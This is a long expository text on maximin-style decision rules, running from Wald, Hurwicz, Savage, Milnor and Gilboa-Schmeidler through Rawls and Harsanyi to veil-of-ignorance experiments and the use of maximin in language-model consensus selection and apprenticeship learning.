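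For 100 tosses the statistician adds five heads and five tails, and the two estimates compare as follows.

| True *p* | Risk of *X*/100 | Risk of (*X* + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.7 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.8 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.9 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimate lowers the worst-case risk by 17%, but the frequency has a lower risk whenever *p* is outside the range from about 0.29 to 0.71. The frequency's average risk, weighting all values of *p* equally, is 0.00167, which is also lower than the minimax estimate's. With 10,000 tosses, the minimax estimate lowers the worst-case risk by only 2%, and it has a lower risk than the frequency only when *p* is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Few statisticians would accept a higher risk for most coins in return for such a small reduction in the worst case.

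The least favourable prior is also hard to interpret as a belief, because a belief about a coin should not depend on how many times someone plans to toss it. The prior's standard deviation around 1/2 is about 0.15 for 100 tosses and about 0.05 for 10,000. It changes because the prior must put its weight where the statistician's task is hardest.

The minimax rule depends on the choice of loss, just as the answer for the caffeine pills depended on the choice of units. If the loss is the squared error divided by *p*(1 − *p*), so that a given error counts for more when the coin is heavily biased, then the frequency has a constant risk of 1/*n* and is minimax.

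### Three rivals

Other rules also work without a prior. The table below shows payoffs, instead of losses, for four options in three states. The decision-maker must choose one option without randomising.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest | Average | Halfway between lowest and highest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | **5** | 7 |
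| R | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | **4.33** | 4.5 | 8 |
| S | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | **5** |

Maximin selects P. The rule of equal probabilities, which goes back to Laplace, treats the three states as equally likely and selects R.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in notes for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) dates these notes to 1951. His rule gives a weight of α to an option's best payoff and 1 − α to its worst. It selects P, as maximin does, when α is below 0.2, R when α is between 0.2 and 0.4, and Q when α is 1/2.

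The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. S has regrets of 5, 5 and 2, and every other option has a largest regret above 5, so the rule chooses S. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards. Alignment researchers have since used it to train agents. In the coin problem, it gives the same answer as Wald's rule, because someone who knew *p* could estimate it with no loss, so the regret equals the loss.

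### What each rule gives up

The four rules make four different choices, and one way to compare them is by the general requirements each one meets. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 memorandum for the research organisation RAND that appeared in print in 1954. He listed ten requirements, including that relabelling the states should make no difference and that an option that is better in every state should rank higher. No rule meets all ten. For each rule, the table lists a requirement it breaks and a change to the payoffs above that shows the violation.

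| Rule | Demand that it breaks | Change | Choice before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Dividing a state into two identical ones should not matter | Divide state 1 in two | R, then Q |
| Maximin | A bonus or charge for every option in one state should not matter | Subtract 2 in state 1 | P, then S |
| Hurwicz, α = 1/2 | The same demand about bonuses | Add 3 in state 2 | Q, then R |
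| Minimax regret | Adding or removing another option should not change the ranking of the rest | Remove Q | S, then R |

Maximin, equal probabilities and minimax regret break no other demands on Milnor's list. Hurwicz's rule breaks one more, the demand that an even mixture of two equally good options be no worse than either. At α = 1/2, payoffs of (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) each score 5, but an even mixture of the two pays (5, 5, 0) on average and scores 2.5.

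The requirement about bonuses seems reasonable because the decision-maker receives the bonus or pays the charge whatever they choose. Maximin violates it because the charge can change which state is worst for an option. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model mattered for the same reason. Regret avoids this problem because a charge on every option in a state cancels out in the subtraction.

Minimax regret has a different weakness: removing Q, which nobody using the rule would choose, changes the choice from S to R. Without Q, R's shortfall from the best payoff in state 1 drops from 8 to 3, and S has the largest regret of the three remaining options. A defender could reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so it should depend on which opportunities were available. But then anyone who controls the list of options can influence the choice by adding one that nobody will take.

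*Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) calls the demand that a ranking not depend on how states are divided "State-Individuation Invariance". The demand is attractive because the division can be arbitrary. Rain is one state, or two if someone separates rain with wind from rain without it. But if relabelling the states can't change the ranking either, an option that pays (0, 1, 1) across three states ranks no higher than one that pays (0, 0, 1), even though it pays in one more state. To see why, first compare (0, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 0). Each pays the same in state 2 as in state 3, so those states can be merged. This leaves (0, 1) against (1, 0), which differ only in the labels of the states, so the two options must rank equally. Relabelling also makes (1, 0, 0) equal to (0, 0, 1), so (0, 1, 1) must rank equally with (0, 0, 1) too.

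Hurwicz extended this kind of reasoning to show that, for a decision-maker who knows nothing about the states, only an option's best and worst payoffs can count. Milnor's relabelling requirement assumes the same complete ignorance, because it treats every state alike.

### A set of probability distributions

People often know something about the probabilities they face, but not enough to justify a single prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) give a rule for this case in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which became a journal article in 1989. They begin with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour.

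Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this. Preferring urn A when betting on black implies that black has a probability below 1/2 in urn B, and preferring urn A when betting on red implies the same of red, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that such a person considers a set *C* of probability distributions and values each option *f* by its worst expected utility over the set:

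$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[u(f)\big],$$

where *u* is the utility of an outcome. If the person thinks that the probability of black in urn B is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and utility is proportional to money, each bet on urn B is worth $40 and each bet on urn A is worth $50. When *C* contains one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. When *C* contains every distribution over the states, it is maximin.

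Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences follow this rule, for some *u* and some closed and convex set *C*, exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are familiar from other theories of choice: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. If the preferences also satisfy a sixth axiom, that the person prefers some option to another, they determine *C* uniquely.

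The other two axioms concern hedging. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on red from urn B. Whatever the urn contains, this mixture wins with probability 1/2, so it is worth $50, more than either bet alone. The axiom of uncertainty aversion, which Milnor also requires, is that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

Ordinary expected utility requires the stronger independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. The urn example violates this axiom because the two bets on urn B rank equally, but mixing each of them half-and-half with the bet on red gives $50 in one case and $40 in the other. The new axiom, certainty independence, applies only when the third option has the same result in every state, because such an option cannot act as a hedge.

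Gilboa and Schmeidler also conclude that their axioms imply Wald's criterion, since their rule becomes his when *C* is the set of distributions that a statistician considers possible. But a Bayesian with a single prior also satisfies all the axioms, and the axioms don't determine which distributions belong in *C*. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a statistician should be pessimistic over every possible coin.

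### Consistency over time

The axioms concern choices at one moment, and problems arise when the person choosing learns something new. Suppose someone considers every mix of colours in urn B possible and holds a bet that pays $100 if the balls from the two urns match. If *p* is the probability of black in urn B, the chance of a match is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is always 1/2, so the bet is worth $50 before either draw.

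Suppose the ball from urn A is black. The bet then wins only if the ball from urn B is also black, and in the worst case urn B has no black balls, so the bet is worth nothing. The same happens if the first ball is red. This person would refuse $49 for the bet before the first draw and accept $1 for it afterwards, whichever colour came up. Someone who foresaw this would pay not to see the first ball.

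Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), restore consistency by restricting the sets of distributions a person may use. In this example, the person has to add distributions in which the colour from urn B depends on the colour from urn A. The worst of these makes a match impossible, so the bet is worth nothing from the start and the person loses the benefit of the hedge.

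Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed another solution in *Infra-Bayesianism* (2020), a series of essays on the mathematics of AI agents. Guarantees for Bayesian agents usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right, which is unrealistic for an agent too small to contain an exact model of the world. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. For example, it may fix every second digit of a sequence and leave the others completely open. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected reward over the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

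What differs is the response to an observation. Ordinary updating discards the cases that the observation rules out and rescales each distribution to sum to one. Kosoy and Appel keep each distribution at its original scale and add the reward that it promised in the discarded cases. If the agent has observed the event *L*, it ranks its remaining options *f* by

$$\min_{P\in C}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[f\cdot \mathbf 1_{L}\big]+\mathbb{E}_P\big[g\cdot \mathbf 1_{\text{not }L}\big]\Big),$$

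where *g* is the reward under the agent's plan for the cases outside *L*, and the symbol **1** equals 1 in the cases named and 0 elsewhere. A final rescaling puts the values on the usual scale without changing their order. The quantity in the large brackets is the expected reward of the whole plan, as the agent would have calculated it before the observation. An option therefore ranks highest now only if it was also the best way to complete the plan in advance.

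In the urn example, suppose the agent planned to keep the bet whatever the colour of the first ball, and that ball is black. Keeping the bet scores 100*p*/2 + 100(1 − *p*)/2 = $50 for every *p*. Selling it for $1 scores 1/2 + 100(1 − *p*)/2, which is $0.50 in the worst case, when every ball in urn B is black, so the agent keeps the bet.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice depends on cases that it knows did not happen. If it had planned to sell after a red ball, then after a black one keeping the bet would score $0.50 at worst and selling would score $1, so it would sell, even though the urns and the observation are the same. Keeping the bet in both cases is worth $50 in advance, against $1 for selling in both, so an agent that compares whole plans at the start will choose to keep it. But it has to remember that plan, because it cannot work out what to do from the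 ball alone.

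## Rawls's worst-off group and Harsanyi's objection

When political philosophers use maximin, the columns of the table are usually positions in a society, and the options are ways of organising it. The best-known example is John Rawls's argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off.

### The difference principle

Rawls named this requirement the difference principle. It ranks a society's main institutions by the prospects of the least advantaged group. Rawls measured those prospects in primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which people have reason to want whatever their other aims. The principle permits inequality. Surgeons may earn more than others, for example, if the higher pay attracts enough good surgeons to leave the poorest group better off than equal pay would. Rawls gave priority to two other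 requirements, that everyone must have the same basic liberties and a fair chance of reaching the better-paid positions. A government that follows Rawls therefore cannot normally trade away political rights for higher incomes, even for the poorest.

To justify these principles, Rawls imagined people choosing them behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their class, talents, aims in life, attitude to risk or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. Nobody can tell which principles would favour them, so nobody can bargain for an advantage. They also have the same information and reason equally well, so an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all, and Rawls could treat the agreement as a single person's choice.

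That person is much like Wald's statistician, who chooses an option without knowing which column is real. Rawls remarked that his principles are the ones a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society. But he added that the people behind the veil don't believe in such an enemy, because they should not reason from false premises. He also denied that maximin is a good general rule for uncertain choices. He thought it reasonable when the person choosing has almost no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible results of the other options.

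Rawls argued that the choice behind the veil has all three features. The veil hides the probabilities. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, including the basic liberties, which people would not want to risk for more money. A utilitarian principle might justify a serious loss of liberty for some if the benefit to others were large enough. In his 2001 restatement of the theory, he wrote that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor part in the argument and that the other two features are crucial.

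### A flight to Chicago

John Harsanyi had used a similar veil since 1953 to defend utilitarianism. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) gives the example of someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that someone who followed maximin could never cross a street. By contrast, if death scores 0, the New York job 95 and the Chicago job 100, expected utility favours the flight whenever the chance of a crash is below 5%.

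The example shows that maximin is a bad general rule, which Rawls had already accepted. Harsanyi therefore attacks the difference principle directly. He imagines a doctor who has only enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. The cancer patient is worse off, so under the difference principle that patient gets the drug, although the other would gain far more from it. More generally, under this principle the worst-off person's interest overrides everyone else's, even if that person has almost nothing at stake and the others have a great deal.

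Rawls saw this priority as a way of respecting people as ends in themselves, an idea he took from Immanuel Kant. Sacrificing the worst-off for a greater total would use them as a means. Harsanyi answers that denying someone a scarce drug does not use that person for anything, and that if it did, denying the drug to the patient who needs it more would be the worse offence.

### An equal chance of being anyone

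Harsanyi keeps the veil but changes the rule for choosing behind it. A person who is judging a society impartially should imagine having the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of its *n* members, and should maximise expected utility. If $u_i$ is the utility of member *i*, the value of the society is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

which is the average utility of its members. This is the average objective again, with people in place of rewards.

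Rawls agreed that anyone who uses probabilities in complete ignorance should assign equal ones, but he objected to using any that did not rest on evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. For example, a person who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins an election, rather than $100 if the candidate loses, shows that they consider a win at least as likely as a loss. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were nearly certain to be the worst-off member of society.

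Ellsberg's urn experiment reveals a gap in this reply, because people who prefer the urn with known proportions, whichever colour they bet on, are not acting on any single probability. Harsanyi's argument applies only to people who accept the axioms of expected utility, and those axioms are part of his dispute with Rawls. Harsanyi also defends equal probabilities on moral grounds, because they give everyone's interests the same weight. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) considers such moral ideals the real source of the disagreement. On his account, Rawls's veil without probabilities represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate people, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent an impersonal point of view in which people's utilities are added together.

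### Rawls's answer and a test case

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and he gives reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. If those reasons succeed, the example of the flight to Chicago doesn't count against maximin as a standard of fairness. The example of the two patients is still relevant to that standard, because it concerns fairness and involves no uncertainty.

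Rawls answered examples of that kind by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a whole society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replies in a postscript that a country also has to decide whether to spend scarce medical resources on the patients who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill, and that this choice may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He is right that the number of people affected can't by itself determine whether maximin applies. Rawls has a better defence if his distinction is about institutions rather than numbers, since a just society can let doctors follow other rules in their work. But health policy is close enough to a society's main institutions that he would still need to answer Harsanyi's larger example.

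The table below compares three imaginary societies, each with three groups of equal size. The first three columns of numbers are incomes in thousands of dollars. The last column gives average utility if utility is the natural logarithm of income, so doubling any income adds the same amount of utility.

| Society | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
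| A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 2.48 |
| B | 9 | 30 | 60 | 33 | 3.23 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 90 | 44 | 2.96 |

The difference principle selects A. Harsanyi's principle selects C if utility is proportional to income, but B if utility is logarithmic in income. A utilitarian can therefore reject C, whose worst-off group is very poor, without adopting maximin.

Rawls's three features make a reasonable case for choosing A over C if an income of 2 is intolerable and an income of 10 is enough. They give much less support for choosing A over B. An income of 9 is hardly intolerable to someone satisfied with 10, and most people care enough about having more to risk losing 1 for a good chance of 30 or 60.

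Rawls considered a similar objection. He conceded that it seems strange for a gain of a billion dollars for the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that real societies do not face such choices, because equal liberties and open competition for good positions tend to make the gains of the better-off benefit the worst-off too. The table gives his reply some support, since a society that could achieve B could probably tax the best-off group by 1 and reach (10, 30, 59), which maximin ranks level with A and leximin ranks above it. But his reply is a claim about economies, so it makes the objection less important in practice without changing the ranking of A over B.

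The difference principle gives an unwelcome answer to a real choice, how much to save for future generations. If technology makes each generation richer than the last, the present generation is the worst-off and should save nothing for its successors. Rawls avoided this conclusion by assuming that people behind the veil care about their descendants, which Harsanyi calls ad hoc. Harsanyi admits that utilitarianism can demand too much saving, since a 1928 calculation by Frank Ramsey implied that a country might have to save more than half its income, but he thinks Ramsey overestimated how much later generations would benefit.

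### The case for leximin

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that maximin violates the strong Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. Under maximin, such a change is an improvement only if it raises the minimum, whereas under leximin it always is. Rawls included leximin in his book, and *Original position arguments* reports that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs both thought Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance supports leximin better than maximin.

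Leximin also has a defence that doesn't use the veil of ignorance. In 1976 Peter Hammond derived it from a short list of axioms, and Steven Strasnick published a derivation of the difference principle from similar ideas the same year. Hammond's axioms include the strong Pareto principle and anonymity, which requires that exchanging two people's positions make no difference. His most distinctive axiom, which concerns equity, applies when a change affects only two people, the worse-off one gains, the better-off one loses, and the worse-off one still has less afterwards. It requires that the result be ranked at least as good as before.

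Many people would accept this for two people and a moderate change. But the axiom places no limit on how much the better-off person may lose, and repeated use of it leads from B to A:

1. Start from B, at (9, 30, 60). Raise the worst-off group to 9.3 and lower the best-off group to 13.9.
2. From (9.3, 30, 13.9), raise the worst-off group to 9.6 and lower the middle group to 11.9.
3. From (9.6, 11.9, 13.9), raise all three groups to reach A, at (10, 12, 14).

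The first two steps follow from the equity axiom, with each group treated as one person, and the third follows from the Pareto principle, so A ranks above B. Someone who accepts the Pareto principle and consistent ranking but finds this conclusion unacceptable has to reject the equity axiom, as Harsanyi would. The dispute remains unsettled, but the derivation reduces it to whether, between two people, any gain to the worse-off one, however small, justifies any loss to the better-off one that leaves their order unchanged.

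### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Both sides have to compare different people's welfare, but in different ways. Maximin requires comparable levels, so that it makes sense to say Ann is worse off than Ben, while a utilitarian sum requires comparable differences, so that it makes sense to say Ann gains more than Ben loses. The table shows how changing the welfare scales affects each rule.

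| Scale | Option X (Ann, Ben) | Option Y (Ann, Ben) | Higher total | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 9 | 4, 6 | X | Y |
| Add 10 to Ann's scores | 12, 9 | 14, 6 | X | X |
| Take the square root of every score | 1.41, 3 | 2, 2.45 | Y | Y |

Adding 10 to Ann's scores, like adding a constant to one reward, changes the maximin choice but not which option has the largest total. Taking square roots keeps everyone in the same order but changes the size of the gains and losses, so Y now has the largest total, while the maximin choice stays the same.

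Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that these requirements largely determine the rule. If a ranking must stay the same when a separate constant is added to each person's scale, and it also satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle and some technical conditions, it must be the utilitarian sum. If it must instead stay the same when any order-preserving change is applied equally to everyone's scale, similar conditions and a mild preference for equality lead to leximin. So the choice between the two rules depends partly on which comparisons between people the scores allow.

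Harsanyi thinks that people can compare utilities between persons, as utilitarianism requires, by imagining themselves with another person's circumstances, tastes and history. He accepts that such estimates are often wrong, but points out that parents and officials make them every day. Rawls is more doubtful, and avoids most of the problem by comparing primary goods instead. Harsanyi concedes that the difference principle depends less on detailed comparisons, and for that reason he recommends maximin as a useful approximation in studies of taxation.

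### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about what rational people would choose, so researchers have tested those claims with laboratory versions of the veil of ignorance. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey (1987) asked groups of students to discuss four principles for distributing income and agree on one. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, or maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Each member then received an income at random from a distribution that fitted the chosen principle.

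The most common choice was the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, which neither Rawls nor Harsanyi had defended. The groups that chose it also had to set the minimum. In the table of three societies, this rule selects B if the minimum is 8 and A if it is 9.5.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which British residents chose between two principles for an AI assistant. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some members had fields with far fewer trees than others. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping the members with the best fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards. The other three members of each group were computer programs,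 though only participants in the fourth study knew this.

The table gives the odds that people behind the veil choose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the odds for people without it. For example, a ratio of 2.6 would raise a share of 50% to 72%.

| Study | Participants recruited | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample, plan registered in advance | 2.6 |
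| 3 | 891 | Participants played the harvest in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral names for the principles | No significant effect |

The large ratio in the first study is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the second and third studies are better guides to the size of the effect. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the results, but the principles were called A and B. The original description of the assistant as helping the "most disadvantaged" players may therefore have produced part of the effect. But the fifth study was small and could have missed an effect as large as the one in the second.

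Weidinger and colleagues also gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have been worse off under that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of the others. Few participants who had chosen the highest total chose it again when it no longer helped them, whether they had first chosen behind the veil (29%) or not (33%).

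These results do not show that people reason as Rawls described. Chance determined which field each participant got, so those behind the veil could have assumed a one-in-four chance of each. Anyone maximising their expected harvest would then have chosen the option with the highest total, but most participants chose to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in these choices, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2%. The second figure probably overstates the influence of fairness, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. The studies also offered no principle with a guaranteed minimum, so they can't show whether participants would have preferred the students' compromise.

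In one of a set of experiments by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019), participants decided whether a hospital should take oxygen from one patient to save nine others. Those who first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten were more willing to save the nine. This result does not favour Harsanyi's view over Rawls's, because the case cannot distinguish them. Someone dies either way, so maximin ranks the two options equally, and leximin favours saving the nine, as utilitarianism does.

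### Consensus statements from a language model

A developer can also build these principles into a system and ask whether the people it serves notice any difference. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that a small group could agree on. Participants in Britain wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 statements from a group's opinions, and a reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft. A formula then combined the members' scores $u_1,\dots,u_n$ to select one statement:

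$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{\,p}+\dots+u_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad p = 1-\alpha.$$

At α = 0 the formula gives the average score. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. At α = 1 the formula is defined separately as the *n*-th root of the product of the scores, which ranks options the same way as the average logarithm of the scores. For the incomes in the three societies, the formula selects C at α = 0 and B at α = 1. It does not select A, the maximin choice, until α reaches a value between 5 and 6.

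Bakker and colleagues compared statements selected by the average, the product and the minimum, using the ratings that participants actually gave. None of the three kinds of statement did best by its own standard, as each should have if the choice of formula mattered. The only statistically significant difference was that statements selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the minimum.

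Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average already tend to satisfy the strongest dissenters, which leaves little for selecting by the minimum to improve. In a separate comparison, selecting by the average raised both the average and the lowest rating compared with a version of the model that did no selecting. Errors in the reward model may also have contributed. Averaging several predictions partly cancels their errors, whereas the minimum is a single prediction and tends to be one that is too low.

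The scores may also not be comparable between people, because the reward model learned from pairs of statements that the same person had rated, which leaves the zero point of each person's scores undetermined. Bakker and colleagues assume for simplicity that the scores are comparable. If the model scored some people's agreement systematically too low, maximising the minimum score would often protect the wrong person.

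## Apprenticeship learning with an unknown reward

Maximin needs a common zero point for its scores. One way to set it is to measure each score as a gain over some existing behaviour. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, did this for a learner that watches an expert and must do as well without ever seeing the reward. Learning from an expert suits tasks that people can perform but can't describe in numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where people balance speed against following distance, lane changes and other factors. They write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well.

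### Features with unknown weights

Both papers assume that a designer can list the features that matter, such as speed or contact with another car, but not how much each one matters. If $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature *i* in situation *s*, the true reward is $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(s)$ for some unknown weights. A policy's total on a feature is

$$\mu_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_i(s_t)\Big],$$

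where γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so each feature acts as one reward in a maximin problem.

Syed and Schapire assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Writing *E* for the expert, their apprentice solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\big[\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_i(E)\big].$$

The apprentice may randomise by drawing one deterministic policy at the start of a run and following it to the end.

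Subtracting the expert's total from the apprentice's removes the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to a feature raises both totals by the same amount. The features' units still matter. The subtraction also means that the maximin value cannot be negative, since copying the expert gives an advantage of zero under every weighting. An expert who randomises at every step might be hard to copy with a mixture of deterministic policies, so Syed and Schapire prove that the value is non-negative with the minimax theorem. If the adversary chooses the weights first, the best policy for those weights does at least as well as the expert, and by the theorem the order of choice does not affect the value.

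The three actions A, B and C, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), show how the expert's behaviour affects the result.

| Expert plays | Expert's rewards | Apprentice plays | Apprentice's rewards | Guaranteed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 1) | A 50%, B 50% | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| A 60%, C 40% | (2.2, 0.4) | A 80%, B 20% | (2.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| A | (3, 0) | A | (3, 0) | 0 |

An expert who plays C leaves room for improvement on both rewards. An expert who plays only A already gets the highest possible score on reward 1, so any departure from A would lose under the weighting that counts only reward 1. The apprentice therefore has to copy the expert, even though A earns nothing on reward 2. Without subtracting the expert's score, maximin would choose the half-and-half policy in all three rows. The subtraction makes the solution reflect the expert's priorities, which is an advantage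 only if those priorities are good.

### Matching the expert

Abbeel and Ng had taken a more cautious approach three years earlier. They allowed both positive and negative weights and looked for a policy whose feature totals are all close to the expert's. If the distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most ε, whatever the weights.

Their algorithm searches for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then plans a policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is below ε. At that point some mixture of the policies has nearly the same totals as the expert. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this as a game in which a judge looks for a weighting that separates the apprentice from the expert, and the apprentice wins with a mixture the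 judge can't tell from the expert.

Syed and Schapire point out that this guarantee keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, so the apprentice can do neither much worse nor much better. If the expert plays C, for example, feature matching aims for (1, 1), although (1.5, 1.5) is available. Syed and Schapire's method also aims to match the expert if the designer lists every feature twice, once with its sign reversed. Any departure from the expert's totals then counts as a loss under some weighting, and the maximin value falls to zero.

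The apprentice can do better than the expert only because the designer has specified whether more or less of each feature is better. If the designer is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, an apprentice with a feature that rewards speed might drive too fast on a street where the expert was right to go slowly. A missing feature causes a similar problem, because the apprentice doesn't have to match the expert on it. Syed and Schapire account for missing features in their error bound by including the largest gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the listed features.

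### Multiplicative weights, step by step

The apprentice has a huge number of deterministic policies to choose from, so solving the game by listing them all is impractical. Syed and Schapire instead adapted the multiplicative-weights method, which Chen and colleagues later used for neural networks, from a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Schapire on very large games. It works as follows:

1. Average the expert's feature totals over the demonstrations, and give each of the *k* features a weight of 1.
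2. Rescale the weights to sum to one, and use any ordinary planning method to find the best policy for the resulting single reward.
3. Compute that policy's total on each feature, subtract the expert's total, and rescale the difference to a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by $\beta^{g_i}$, where β is a little below 1. The features on which the policy did best lose the most weight. Return to step 2.
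5. After *T* rounds, output a mixture that draws one of the *T* policies with equal probability.

Syed and Schapire set $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, so the weights change more gently when there are more rounds.

The last step is necessary because the planner can alternate between A and B, as Chen and colleagues' solver did. A simplified example omits the expert and the rescaling in step 3, and multiplies each weight by $e^{-0.5r}$, where *r* is the reward just earned and 0.5 is the learning rate. If the planner starts with A, reward 1's weight is multiplied by $e^{-1.5}\approx 0.22$, and the weights become 0.22/1.22 ≈ 0.18 and 1/1.22 ≈ 0.82. Playing B then multiplies reward 2's weight by the same factor.

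| Round | Weights before planning | Policy | Its rewards | Average rewards so far | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.82) | B | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.50) | A | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (0.18, 0.82) | B | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |

Each individual policy guarantees 0, however small the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, the weights move only to (0.46, 0.54), but this makes the planner switch completely from A to B. Methods that avoid averaging have to make the policy change gradually as the weights change.

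### Why the average works

The proof follows the total weight before rescaling. Let $w^{(t)}$ be the rescaled weights in round *t* and $g^{(t)}$ the list of rescaled advantages, so that the policy's weighted advantage is $w^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}$. For any *g* between 0 and 1, $\beta^{g}$ is at most $1-(1-\beta)g$, because a convex curve lies below the straight line between two of its points. Each round therefore multiplies the total weight by at most

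$$1-(1-\beta)\,w^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}\ \le\ e^{-(1-\beta)\,w^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}}.$$

The total starts at *k*. After *T* rounds, the weight of feature *i* alone is β raised to the sum of its advantages, and this can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives, for every feature *i*,

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^{(t)}\cdot g^{(t)}\ \le\ \ln k+\ln(1/\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i^{(t)}.$$

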